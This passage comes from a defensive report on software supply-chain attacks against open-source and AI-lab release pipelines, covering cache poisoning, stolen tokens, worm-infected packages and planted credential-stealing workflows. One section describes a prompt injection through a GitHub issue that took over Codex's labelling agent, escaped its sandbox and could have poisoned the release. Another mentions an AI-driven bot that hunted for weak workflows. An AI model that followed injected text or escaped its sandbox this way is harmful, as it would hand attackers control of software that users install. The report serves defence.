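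Khan demonstrated the route only as far as stealing the token. He reconstructed the rest from Angular's public automation code, since testing it would have meant putting bad code on the main branch. The route also depended on a maintainer merging the altered proposal without reviewing it again. Google's reward panel still classed the report as a supply chain compromise of a flagship project and paid $31,337. Because the panel had good reason to look for flaws in the argument, its decision is decent evidence that the route was realistic.

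Google disabled the workflow on December 12, a day after Khan's report, and marked the problem as fixed on December 21. Google responded quickly, but an attacker who scanned repositories automatically, as Khan did, could have found the mistake just as quickly.

Three separate decisions made the problem possible: a test workflow used an unsafe command, a privileged job loaded a shared cache, and a bot was exempt from a review rule. Each probably seemed reasonable to whoever made it. A security team looking only at the Angular repository would have missed the first two, because they were in a neighboring repository. The team needs a list of every bot account and shared token that can affect a release, and of the repositories where each is used. It should apply the strictest repository's rules to all of them. Cancelling approvals after any change, whoever made it, occasionally requires an extra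 click from a maintainer.

GitHub's changes can also alter the risk, so a project that judged its caches safe in 2024 should check again. GitHub has stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they end, which makes this kind of attack harder. However, Khan thinks that a new policy for clearing old cache entries, introduced in November 2025, made such attacks easier than ever.

### Workflows that read public text

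The Angular case involved a branch name, but workflows also read plenty of other text written by strangers, such as pull request titles, comments and issues (public bug reports). An outsider who can't get a code change approved can still open an issue.

UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* reports that Novee Security researchers scanned about 30,000 high-impact GitHub repositories and found more than 300, or about 1%, with privileged workflows that processed untrusted input without adequate safeguards. These workflows did not check who had sent the text, so anyone with a free account could start them. An attacker who can scan as many repositories needs to find only one that is vulnerable.

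Attackers now also automate the search for vulnerable workflows. Between February 21 and 28, 2026, an AI-driven bot called hackerbot-claw attacked projects from Microsoft, DataDog, Aqua Security and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials with write permission, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). A notice on Openwall (2026), dated March 1, reports that the bot looked for workflows that used privileged triggers, ran code from forks, put unchecked input into commands or failed to check who was starting them. These were all ordinary errors that a project could have fixed beforehand, but automation let the bot look for them in many places.

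An AI agent in the workflow adds the risk of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a stranger's message. In a conventional script, a developer can keep text separate from commands by handling it correctly, but a language model processes its instructions and the message as one body of text. No filter reliably stops prompt injection.

OpenAI used such an agent on the public repository of Codex, its AI coding tool. When someone opened an issue, a workflow passed the text to Codex, which suggested labels for it. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, report that an outsider's issue could take control of the agent. They work for the security company Depi, whose product had flagged the workflow. They escaped the agent's sandbox and then used the build cache, as in the TanStack and Angular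 cases. This let them control what OpenAI published as its official Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times a month.

Worty and Madder describe a poisoned release as something a real attacker could have achieved, so this appears to have been a research finding rather than an attack on users. OpenAI agreed to the publication. Depi sells protection against this sort of problem and tells the story with some relish, but it makes a specific claim about a named workflow at a company that could easily have disputed it.

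A real attack could have done severe damage. A coding agent runs on developers' machines with access to their files and often their credentials, and many of those developers work on sensitive software. A poisoned release might also have reached the internal systems of a lab that uses its own coding tool to build its models.

An agent that sorts issues needs very little access, so the remedy is fairly simple. The job that runs the agent should have no secrets except a model API key with a spending limit, and it should not be able to write to any cache that another job reads. A second job can then apply the agent's labels, accepting only those that already exist in the repository. An attacker who takes over the agent can then mislabel an issue, but a maintainer can fix that in seconds.

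### Keeping the publishing job apart

The first priority is to keep the release job from loading anything an outsider's job could have written. The simplest way is to build releases without a cache, as PyPI's advice implies and as TanStack decided to do. This adds a few minutes for a small JavaScript library but may add much more for a large machine-learning project that compiles GPU code. For such a project, vLLM's rule that only main-branch builders can write to the compiler cache is a reasonable alternative. The rule depends on the system correctly identifying which jobs belong to the main branch. TanStack's size-measuring job ran an outsider's code, but GitHub's cache treated the job as one of the project's own.

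Ephemeral machines don't solve this problem, because the cache remains after they are destroyed. For example, PyTorch's ephemeral release machines would not by themselves keep out a tampered file that the build downloads when it starts.

GitHub keeps a separate cache for each repository, so a project can also move its release workflow into a repository where outsiders can't start any workflows. This would be sensible for a lab that publishes a tool from a public repository where many outsiders open issues. As the Angular case shows, the lab would still need to check any bots and tokens that connect the two repositories.

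The project should also separate building from publishing. A build runs large amounts of code, including dependencies and tests, and any of it may be malicious. The publishing job only needs to fetch the finished package and upload it. If npm had accepted tokens only from such a job, the malware in TanStack's build would have had no usable token. It could still have hidden itself in the finished package, though, and the publishing job would have uploaded it if the tests had passed.

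A project can also require a person to approve each release by defining a GitHub environment, a named target such as "release", that no job can use without someone's approval. PyPI recommends environments for projects that use trusted publishing, but noted in its Ultralytics analysis that they are easy to misconfigure. A project may set up an environment on GitHub and forget to make PyPI require it, and PyPI gave no warning of this at the time. A release without approval would then still go through, so an assessor should check the registry's settings as well as GitHub's. TanStack also complains that nobody reviews individual releases once a project has set up trusted publishing.

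The information a release reviewer sees matters as much as the approval itself. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released source code for Claude Code, its AI coding agent, because of a packaging error. None of the boundaries described so far would have helped, since there was no attacker and every person and job involved was trusted. A reviewer who saw only a version number and passing checks would have approved the release, but a list of the files added since the previous version would have given them a much better chance of stopping it.

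The same list would have helped against the TanStack attacker, whose packages each contained a new file of about 2.3 megabytes that was not on the package's own list of contents. A script can compare the two versions and show the differences, so the reviewer has only a few lines to read. The reviewer's workload depends on how often a project releases. vLLM releases every two weeks and could easily do the check. TanStack started its release workflow on every merge, and a maintainer who has to approve several releases a day will soon stop reading the differences.

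### What workflow scanners catch and miss

Several free tools scan workflow files for insecure patterns. TanStack chose one of them as a compulsory check, and PyPI suggests the same tool as a starting point. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) measured how well such tools work.

The researchers narrowed 30 candidates to nine scanners that are open source, actively maintained and able to run on an ordinary computer. They then sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten types of weakness and asked the tools' maintainers to check the classification. Five replied. They tested the scanners on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories belonging to nine large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA.

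The scanners' results differed widely. For weak integrity checks on stored files, the category that includes cache problems, zizmor reported 3,620 findings in 1,969 workflows, while poutine, a more selective scanner, reported 125 in 30. To find out which was more accurate, two of the researchers independently examined a sample of 54 workflows by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 448 weaknesses, and only four of the workflows had none.

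The comparison uses precision, the share of a scanner's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of the real weaknesses that it finds.

| Scanner | Types of weakness compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | The seven that it shares with poutine | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| poutine | The same seven | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| zizmor | Excessive permissions, injection, privileged triggers | 0.40 | 0.71 |
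| scorecard | The same three | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| poutine | The same three | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| semgrep | Injection only | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| semgrep | Privileged triggers only | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In the first comparison, a team using zizmor would have had to discard more than three in four reports and would still have missed two in five weaknesses. Poutine would have given the team far less to read, but it missed almost nine in ten weaknesses. No scanner in the table found as many as three-quarters of the weaknesses it was meant to detect.

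The tools did much better at spotting outside scripts that a workflow refers to by a movable label instead of a fixed hash. These made up 330 of the 448 weaknesses. The scanner pinny found 87% of them and scharf 90%, with almost no false alarms, and both can fix them automatically. But fixing all 330 would not change a workflow like TanStack's.

Some of these figures rest on very few cases. The sample contained only three privileged-trigger weaknesses, and semgrep's perfect precision there reflects one correct finding. The researchers used scanner versions from the first half of 2025, with default settings, on workflows collected in February 2026, so newer versions may do better. Smaller projects may have more weaknesses than these repositories, whose owners tend to have stricter security practices.

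Scanners also have a limit that better rules would only partly remove. Whether a workflow is dangerous often depends on things outside its own file, such as which other job loads its cache, which bot is exempt from review, or what the registry will accept. A scanner can show where an outsider gets in, but someone still has to work out where the outsider could go next.

Automated tools found the entry points in both the Angular and Codex cases. Khan's scanner flagged the Angular workflow within a day or so, and Depi's platform flagged the Codex issue labeller. Depi's customers took the Codex alert for a false positive because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable. A busy security engineer might have closed the Angular alert too, because the workflow had a read-only token and no secrets. Before closing such an alert, an engineer should check whether the job can write anything that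 a more privileged job will later read.

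## Limiting release credentials and signing keys

Keeping outsiders' code away from the release job makes credential theft less likely, but a project should still plan for a leak. The damage depends on what the leaked credential gives access to and how long it remains valid, as the bot accounts' tokens at PyTorch and the old PyPI token at Ultralytics showed.

The first step is to inventory release credentials, which is easiest to do by starting from what users download. For each package, container image, desktop app and download folder, the team lists every credential that someone could use to replace it, then every place that holds a copy of that credential. The CI/CD system's secret settings are the obvious place to look. Copies also turn up on employees' computers, in configuration files, in repository history, which keeps deleted files, and with outside apps that employees have connected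 to their GitHub accounts.

| Credential | Who can obtain it | How long it lasts | What it can publish | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored registry token | Any job that receives it; anyone who copies it from a maintainer's computer | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Every package it covers | Trusted publishing |
| Personal access token | Its owner, any program on the owner's computer, any job that receives it | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Code, workflows and release pages in every repository it covers | The job's own token, limited to one repository |
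| Cloud key | Any job that receives it; anyone who finds it in code or old commits | Until someone deletes it | Files in release storage, and whatever else its account may change | An identity token exchanged for a narrow cloud role |
| Short-lived identity token | Any code running in the permitted job | Minutes | Whatever accepts that workflow's identity | Nothing better yet; a separate human approval limits it |
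| Code-signing certificate and its private key | Any job, person or repository with a copy | Often years, unless the issuer revokes it | Nothing directly, but it makes any file look like the company's own | A signing service that never releases the key |

A stolen registry token, personal access token or cloud key works from the thief's own computer, long after the job that leaked it has ended. Personal access tokens are easy to leave out of an inventory because they don't usually upload packages. But a thief can use one with write access to a repository to change the workflow that uploads them, so a project that adopts trusted publishing but leaves such tokens in circulation can still be made to publish a malicious release.

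### OpenAI's signing workflow

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026 attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. Both installed a program that let the attackers control the machine remotely. The versions were available for only a few hours, but the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines. Researchers attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency.

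On March 31 a GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious Axios releases, version 1.14.1. As OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains, the company used that workflow to sign its macOS apps. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app and command-line tool, and the Atlas browser, along with the material used to notarise them. Apple notarises an app by scanning it and recording that it passed, and macOS by default blocks downloaded apps that lack this record. Someone who stole both the certificate and the notarisation material could have produced a fake ChatGPT app that a Mac would accept as genuine.

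OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not take the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and other factors it did not name. The company has an interest in a reassuring answer, but it also acted as if the certificate had been stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the certificate, rebuilt its Mac apps, and checked that all past notarisations were expected and that nobody had altered its published software.

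Replacing the certificate also created work for users. Everyone with an OpenAI app on a Mac had to update by May 8, after which older versions would get no support and might stop working. Businesses that allow only listed apps on their Macs had to change any rule tied to the certificate's fingerprint, according to OpenAI's help page.

OpenAI stopped new notarisations under the old certificate at once but left the certificate valid for about four more weeks, because revoking it immediately would have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. During those weeks, macOS would by default still have blocked a fake app signed with the old certificate, because Apple checks notarisation separately from the signature, though a user could have overridden the warning. On a platform without a second check, a company would have had to choose between leaving a possibly stolen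 key in use and breaking its own products.

#### Job order and a separate signing job

The incident is a good argument for loading a certificate as late as possible. If a job installs its packages and builds the app first, malware that runs only during installation finds no certificate to copy. But a remote-control program can keep running until the job ends, so it would still be there when the certificate was loaded. OpenAI has not published the job's exact sequence, so outsiders can't tell how close the malware came to the certificate.

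Signing the app in a second job on a fresh machine gives much better protection. The first job installs packages, builds the app and runs the tests without access to the signing certificate. The second job fetches the finished app, checks that its hash matches the one the first job recorded, signs it and submits it for notarisation. It installs nothing from a public registry. With this setup, the malicious Axios version would have run in the first job, without access to the certificate.

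It could still have altered the app before the signing job received it, and OpenAI's genuine signature would have covered the alteration. The signing job therefore needs the same review of changed files as any other release.

A signing service goes further by keeping the private key on its own protected hardware. The job sends the service a file's hash and gets back a signature, so malware in the job could request signatures but could not steal the key. The service also records every request. After an incident like OpenAI's, the company could check that record and would probably not need to make every Mac user update because of a theft that may not have happened.

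#### The stated root causes and the second replacement

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow that referred to an outside script by a floating tag, which can be moved to different code, instead of a fixed commit hash. The workflow also did not set `minimumReleaseAge`, which blocks packages published too recently. A one-day minimum would have blocked a version that existed for a few hours.

Both explanations cover how the malware got in, but not why a job that downloaded packages from a public registry could also reach a signing certificate. The second question is at least as important, because some malicious package will eventually get past any waiting period.

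OpenAI soon had to replace its certificates again. In May, malware from the TanStack compromise ran on two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories they could read. OpenAI said the affected repositories included signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products, and it also listed Android keys as affected. It found no misuse. Mac users got a second deadline, June 12, five weeks after the first.

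The company had been phasing in tighter controls since the Axios incident, including the release-age setting and protection of credentials in its CI/CD pipeline, but the two devices had not yet received the new configuration. An inventory of only the signing workflow would have missed this exposure. Certificates should not be in source repositories, because anyone who can read the code can copy them, and so can malware on their computers.

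### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing replaces the stored registry token with an exchange that takes place at each release:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow file may publish the package. The maintainer can also name a GitHub environment that the job must use.
2. When the workflow runs, its publishing job asks the CI/CD provider for a short-lived identity token.
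3. The registry checks the provider's signature and compares the repository and workflow named in the token with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, the registry gives the job permission to upload for a few minutes.

With trusted publishing, a project's settings contain no password between releases for an attacker to find. GitHub, which also runs npm, calls removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline the most effective single step against the recent wave of attacks. In April 2026, npm extended trusted publishing to CircleCI, which competes with GitHub's own CI/CD service.

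The registry can identify which workflow sent a request, but not which program inside the workflow sent it. TanStack's attacker exploited this with code that took the identity token from the release job's memory. Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* describes the same danger in a May 2026 campaign, where the security company SafeDep considered the theft of these tokens the worst outcome because thieves could use them to impersonate the workflow. A token lifetime of a few minutes does little to stop an automated program.

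An attacker may not need to steal the token. Trend Micro reports that someone used an injection flaw in a workflow of elementary-data, a Python package, to start the project's own release pipeline. The pipeline then built a malicious package, signed it as usual and published it to PyPI and GitHub's container registry.

Trusted publishing also doesn't prevent someone from publishing through a maintainer's own account. The Axios attackers used this route, and a project has to restrict it separately. In June 2026, npm began making high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice a takeover.

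The best addition so far is staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026. A workflow can upload a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An attacker who stole the job's identity could only add versions to the approval queue. Staged publishing is optional, though, and the approver still has to check the package's contents. In June, GitHub also made the shared build cache read-only for less trusted workflows, which blocks the path from test job to release job that the TanStack attacker used.

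### The planted-workflow campaigns of autumn 2026

In September, October and November 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to add secret-stealing code to tens of thousands of repositories. They logged in as real developers, so they did not need a flaw in GitHub. When they pushed changes, each project's CI/CD system ran them with that project's secrets.

Press reports of these attacks are very similar, and a few of the dates are misleading. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) was published on November 9, a day before a different campaign began, but it describes attacks from early October. The evidence points to at least three campaigns that used overlapping sets of stolen accounts.

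**GhostAction** first appeared in September 2025 and returned a year later. It adds a workflow that looks like a security audit and sends the repository's secrets to the attacker's server. On October 8, 2026, the attacker used the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote the popular game engine pyxel, to plant the workflow in 27 repositories. Eight hours later it was planted in 318 repositories in 16 minutes through the account of Henry Wu, the original author of Uber's athenadriver, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The October version also searched each repository's full history for keys that someone had committed and later deleted, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter.

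The **Gheist** attack started on September 15, 2026. In *Gheist*, written for the cloud security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) consider it distinct from GhostAction because it uses different files and no outside server. The Gheist workflow wrote the secrets, lightly disguised, into its log. The attacker then downloaded the log through GitHub's ordinary interface and deleted the workflow run.

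The wfx-loot campaign began on November 10. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request in each repository to test whether the stolen credential could write there, then pushed the stealer to some of them and usually reversed the change within minutes. Aikido, the security company that named the campaign, thinks the attacker was probably not the one behind GhostAction. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that accounts GhostAction had used were significantly more likely to turn up in wfx-loot, and that in more than 100 repositories the new attacker inserted the stealer into GhostAction's own workflow files. This pattern would appear if two attackers had copies of the same stolen credentials, or if one attacker used two sets of tools, though a single attacker would have little reason to build on the old files.

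| Campaign | Period | Accounts | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, first wave | September 2025 | 327 | 817 |
| GhostAction, second wave | August 31 to September 30, 2026 | 373 owners | 772, all public |
| GhostAction, October | From October 7, 2026 | More than 500 by October 9 | Tens of thousands |
| Gheist | From September 15, 2026 | More than 850 by late October | No count, but more than 13,500 planted branches |
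| wfx-loot | From November 10, 2026 | 4,837 | 61,764 tested; stealer ran in at least 1,806 |

The wfx-loot figures measure different things, and headlines have used the largest. Aikido counted 61,764 repositories that received the test pull request and 1,806 where the stealer ran. A day later, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that it had run in at least 1,835. SafeDep counted 8,093 repositories that received malicious changes, whether or not anything ran, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). These counts cover only public repositories, so they are minimums and offer little reassurance to a company whose code is mostly private.

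#### Where the credentials came from

McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's tokens to infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens from personal computers, and others to earlier supply chain attacks such as the Trivy compromise in March. They also found 57 accounts that Megalodon, the May campaign, had already used. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hudson Rock, which tracks infostealer infections, matched 331 of 978 usernames from Megalodon's affected repositories to infected computers. Hudson Rock called its conclusion definitive, but a match shows that malware was on the owner's computer at some point. This is strong evidence that infostealers were the source for that third of the accounts and weaker evidence for the rest.

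Connected apps were another source of credentials. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found 173 test pull requests, from 19 accounts, that used tokens GitHub had issued to the hosting company Fly.io's app. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io, and most of the campaign used other credentials, such as personal access tokens. But a developer who connected the app once and forgot about it would be unlikely to list its tokens among the credentials that can change a release.

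### Which controls limited the losses

GitHub's automatic hold on suspicious runs had the clearest success. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was waiting for an approval that never came, so the stealer did not execute. But the hold was also in force when GhostAction's workflows ran in October and when wfx-loot ran in at least 1,806 public repositories, so it is not reliable. Gheist succeeded in private repositories and on Enterprise Server, where the hold does not apply. In some organisations, the attacker copied private code first and hours later used stolen cloud credentials to list the contents of the company's secret store.

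In October, Gheist's operator added a second job for repositories with self-hosted runners. It searched the machine for keys to AI services, including Anthropic and Hugging Face, and for the machine's cloud role. The job had several bugs, and GitHub held it back in public repositories. A lab with private code and its own runners would have had to rely on its own controls to stop the job.

Narrow access limited wfx-loot more than any other control did. StepSecurity writes that the attacker pushed the stealer only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run. This was partly luck, since some repositories probably had no workflow worth hijacking. About one in six test pull requests went to repositories that the account holder did not own but could write to as a collaborator or member. Wu had the same kind of access to athenadriver. Removing former contributors,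 and giving current ones write access only where they use it, costs nothing and would have directly reduced the number of repositories exposed this way.

A planted workflow can't steal a secret that the repository doesn't have. Trusted publishing and using cloud roles instead of stored keys both help, but they depend on how strictly the receiving system checks the job's identity. AWS logs show that planted Gheist branches obtained victims' cloud roles, so those roles accepted newly created branches. A role should accept only the main branch or a named release environment.

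Environments also need their own access rules. Gheist listed each repository's environments and took their secrets too, often production credentials. Restricting an environment to the main branch or requiring a reviewer's approval should have blocked the planted job.

**A CI/CD role should not be able to manage identities.** Where wfx-loot got into AWS and Azure, it created long-lived access keys, changed a role so that any AWS account could use it, and registered new trusted identities with Azure applications. The changes to roles and identities keep working after the owner has replaced every stolen password. A job that uploads releases does not need to change who can log in, and without that permission wfx-loot could have taken only what the role could reach.

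Some common defences did little. Gheist's workflow gave its job token no permissions because it did not need them to read the secrets, so a scanner that looks for excessive permissions would not have flagged it. Requiring status checks was not enough to protect branches, because wfx-loot forged passing results; a required review by a second person is harder to fake. Blocking the attackers' addresses could not stop Gheist, which used only GitHub. It worked against wfx-loot only until November 12, when new copies began sending stolen data through the messaging service Telegram.

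The attackers mostly did not compromise releases. By October 9, the security company Socket had seen no malicious packages from GhostAction on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust registry. In the first wave, one hijacked account could write to FastUUID, a package that the widely used AI library LiteLLM depends on, but GitGuardian found that the attacker had published nothing there in three days. wfx-loot did get into a PHP package and a Go module, because those projects publish automatically when the code changes. At least 50 of the hijacked accounts appear to belong to people who publish packages, and an attacker more interested in releases than in secrets could have done much more with them.

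## Admitting packages and build tools from outside

An attacker who can't run a job on a lab's runners may not need to, because the lab brings in outside code itself. Employees' computers and build jobs download packages, scripts and editor extensions all day, and many tools take the newest version by default. Someone at the lab therefore has to decide when to admit a new version, and a worm in May 2026 showed what happens when tools install new versions automatically.

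### Two computers at OpenAI

On May 11, 2026, attackers compromised more than 170 npm and PyPI packages, including TanStack's, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The hacking group TeamPCP was behind the malware, a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud that spread by republishing its victims' packages.

The infection of two employees' computers led OpenAI to replace its signing certificates for the second time that spring. The company also isolated the affected systems, ended the users' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted its code-deployment workflows. It found no theft of other code.

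After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in a release-age setting and software that checks where new packages come from, but the two computers did not have the new configuration yet. OpenAI writes that this configuration would have prevented the download, which is plausible because the malicious versions had only just appeared.

A strict package setting can break people's work, so a phased rollout makes sense. The first phase should include the computers of anyone who can read repositories of signing certificates.

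### Mistral's advisory and the attackers' claim

Mistral, a French company that trains its own language models, passed the malware on to others. The worm published infected versions of the packages that developers use to call Mistral's models, nine on npm (three each of three packages) and one on PyPI. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) gives the npm window as 22:45 UTC on May 11 to 01:53 the next morning.

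The npm versions did nothing because their setup program referred to a file that didn't exist, but the PyPI version worked. On Linux, as soon as a program loaded the package, it started a background process that collected credentials, according to Mistral (2026). Mistral traced the incident to one affected developer's device, reported no impact on its infrastructure and closed the investigation on May 14. It did not explain how the worm got from the device to the registries, though a publishing token stored on the device would have been enough.

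Someone using the TeamPCP name then offered Mistral's internal code for $25,000 and threatened to leak all of it if nobody bought it within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the post included repository names but no sample files or technical proof. Apostol, in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, noted that Mistral's advisory didn't confirm any such theft. Mistral later made a fuller statement, which TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes.

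| Account | What the attackers reached | What they did not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's advisory | One developer's device and the published packages | Mistral's infrastructure |
| The sale post | About 450 internal repositories, 5 GB in all, covering training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and inference | No limits mentioned |
| Mistral's later statement | A codebase management system and some packages | Core code repositories, hosted services, user data, research and testing environments |

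The two accounts of the Mistral incident can both be true if the worm found a login for the code system on the developer's device. The attackers could then have copied repositories without breaking into a server. Still, a customer who read only the advisory would have concluded that no internal code was at risk.

Which repositories the attackers copied is still in dispute. The post listed names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "chatbot-security-evaluation", which don't sound peripheral, but a list of names is easy to make up. The size of the data is more informative. Five gigabytes across 450 repositories is about 11 megabytes each, which is reasonable for source code and far too little for the weights of a large model. The attackers probably took some internal code, but nobody has shown publicly that it included anything Mistral would call core.

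On September 17, someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported the next day that Mistral denied any intrusion. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that the code on sale looked a lot like the code leaked in May. If it was the same code, Mistral's denial was accurate, and the code was still circulating four months after the leak.

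By then Australian police had arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being leading members of TeamPCP. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) dates the arrests to August 26 and cites a police estimate of more than a thousand compromised organisations. Arresting the men and changing passwords could not get back code that had already been copied.

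### The tj-actions compromise and commit pinning

Build jobs on GitHub download third-party scripts called actions. A workflow usually refers to an action by a movable tag such as "v45", and many maintainers deliberately move their tags so that users get small fixes automatically.

In March 2025, an attacker took advantage of this through tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a proposed change touches. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker used a token with write access to the action's repository to point its tags, v1 through v45.0.7, at a single malicious commit. Every workflow that called one of those tags then ran the new code, although nobody had edited the workflow. The code printed the job's secrets into its log, which anyone can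 read if the repository is public.

Gooding (2025) reports in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Puts Thousands of Projects at Risk* that StepSecurity discovered the attack after noticing an unexpected destination in network traffic. The damage seems to have been smaller than the number of repositories suggests. Endor Labs, another security company, told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of harm to libraries or containers built with the action.

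Projects that had pinned changed-files to a commit before March 14 were protected, because they kept running the version they had chosen. A pinned workflow names the action by its commit hash, which is calculated from the commit's contents, so nobody can point that hash at different code. Anyone adding a pin should copy the hash from the action's official release, because GitHub may display a commit from a stranger's fork as though it belonged to the original repository.

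#### Actions that call other actions

Pinning covers only the action that a workflow names directly. Attackers stole the tj-actions project's token because one of its workflows used an action that called another, reviewdog/action-setup. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends that users check whether they ran reviewdog/action-setup between 18:42 and 20:31 UTC on March 11. That compromise lasted less than two hours, in a tool most of the victims had probably never heard of, and led three days later to the tj-actions compromise, which affected 23,000 repositories.

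Pinning the middle action to a commit might not have protected tj-actions. If the code at that commit calls another action by a movable tag, the workflow still downloads whatever the tag points to when it runs.

The first target appears to have been agentkit, an open-source tool from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out transactions. Unit 42 found that the attacker had prepared code specifically for it. The attacker obtained a token with write access to agentkit less than two hours before the wider attack began, but couldn't use Coinbase's secrets or publish a package.

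#### What GitHub has changed

Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators make any workflow fail if it calls an action without a full commit hash (GitHub, 2025). The company also introduced immutable releases, whose tags and files can't change after publication, but a lab can rely on these only for actions whose maintainers have opted in. Astral, which makes the Python package installer uv, stopped publishing short, movable tags for its setup action, citing tj-actions. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* explains that users now have to name a complete version.

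GitHub acknowledged in its March 2026 roadmap that hashes are hard to manage at scale and don't reveal indirect calls. Its more important planned change was a new section in workflow files that would record the hash of every action, direct or indirect. If a hash didn't match, the run would stop before any job started. GitHub aimed to release a public preview within three to six months. Until a lab has this feature working, its engineers have to read each action they use and check what it calls.

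### Lockfiles, mirrors and install scripts

A lockfile does for packages what pinning does for actions, and it already covers indirect dependencies. It lists the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash of each file. A build that installs strictly from the lockfile won't pick up a malicious release published after the lockfile was last updated.

The protection ends when someone updates the lockfile, and bots often make these updates. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, and its competitor Renovate propose new versions, and some projects merge the proposals automatically. The attackers uploaded the malicious Axios version at 00:20 on March 31, 2026. Five minutes later, Dependabot had added it to a public repository, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. GitGuardian thinks people trust these routine proposals more than ones written by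 a person and often approve them without much scrutiny. A lab should treat a change to a lockfile as a change to its code, because the next build will use the new version.

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a public registry. Laptops and runners download from the mirror, and the mirror downloads from npm or PyPI under rules the company sets. A mirror would have helped with OpenAI's rollout problem. If the company enforces its rules on the mirror and blocks direct connections to the public registries, a laptop with old settings gets the same protection as an updated one. The security team can also use the mirror's records to find which machines fetched a bad package, instead of searching every computer.

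However, a mirror can keep a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it. For this reason, Mistral advised customers to check their mirrors, caches and container images. Anyone who runs a mirror needs a quick way to remove a version from it and from everything built with that version.

A lab can also set its package managers not to run install scripts, the programs that some packages start during installation. TanStack's malware ran that way, so this setting would have stopped it on a machine that only installed the package. It would not have stopped the malware in Mistral's PyPI package, which ran when a program loaded the package. Some legitimate packages need their install scripts, for instance to compile code for a particular processor, and a lab can allow those by name.

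### A worked example of the cooling-off period

A cooling-off period is the delay that a release-age setting like OpenAI's imposes on new versions. It relies on people finding malicious releases quickly. If a malicious release stays on the registry for time *L* before its removal, and the lab waits for time *D* before accepting new versions, the lab can install the release only if *L* is longer than *D*. The safety margin is *D* minus *L*.

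Without a delay before adopting new package versions, even a short exposure matters. The compromised versions of Mistral's npm packages were available for 3 hours 8 minutes, and a project that merges changes as fast as vLLM would merge about eight in that time. If its builds always took the newest version of every dependency, each merge could have brought in the malware, as could any test run on a proposed change.

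The table shows the margins for five malicious releases. It includes a two-hour delay because VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, uses the same delay for extensions.

| Malicious release | Time live (*L*) | Delay of two hours | Delay of one day | Delay of seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Blocked by 1 h 20 min | Blocked by 23 h 20 min | Blocked by almost 7 days |
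| Axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Let in | Blocked by 21 h | Blocked by 6 days 21 h |
| Mistral on npm, May 2026 | 3 h 8 min | Let in | Blocked by 20 h 52 min | Blocked by 6 days 20 h 52 min |
| Mistral on PyPI, May 2026 | Between 2 and 4 hours | Let in | Blocked by at least 20 h | Blocked by at least 6 days 20 h |
| Ultralytics, first version, December 2024 | About 12 hours | Let in | Blocked by 12 h | Blocked by 6 days 12 h |

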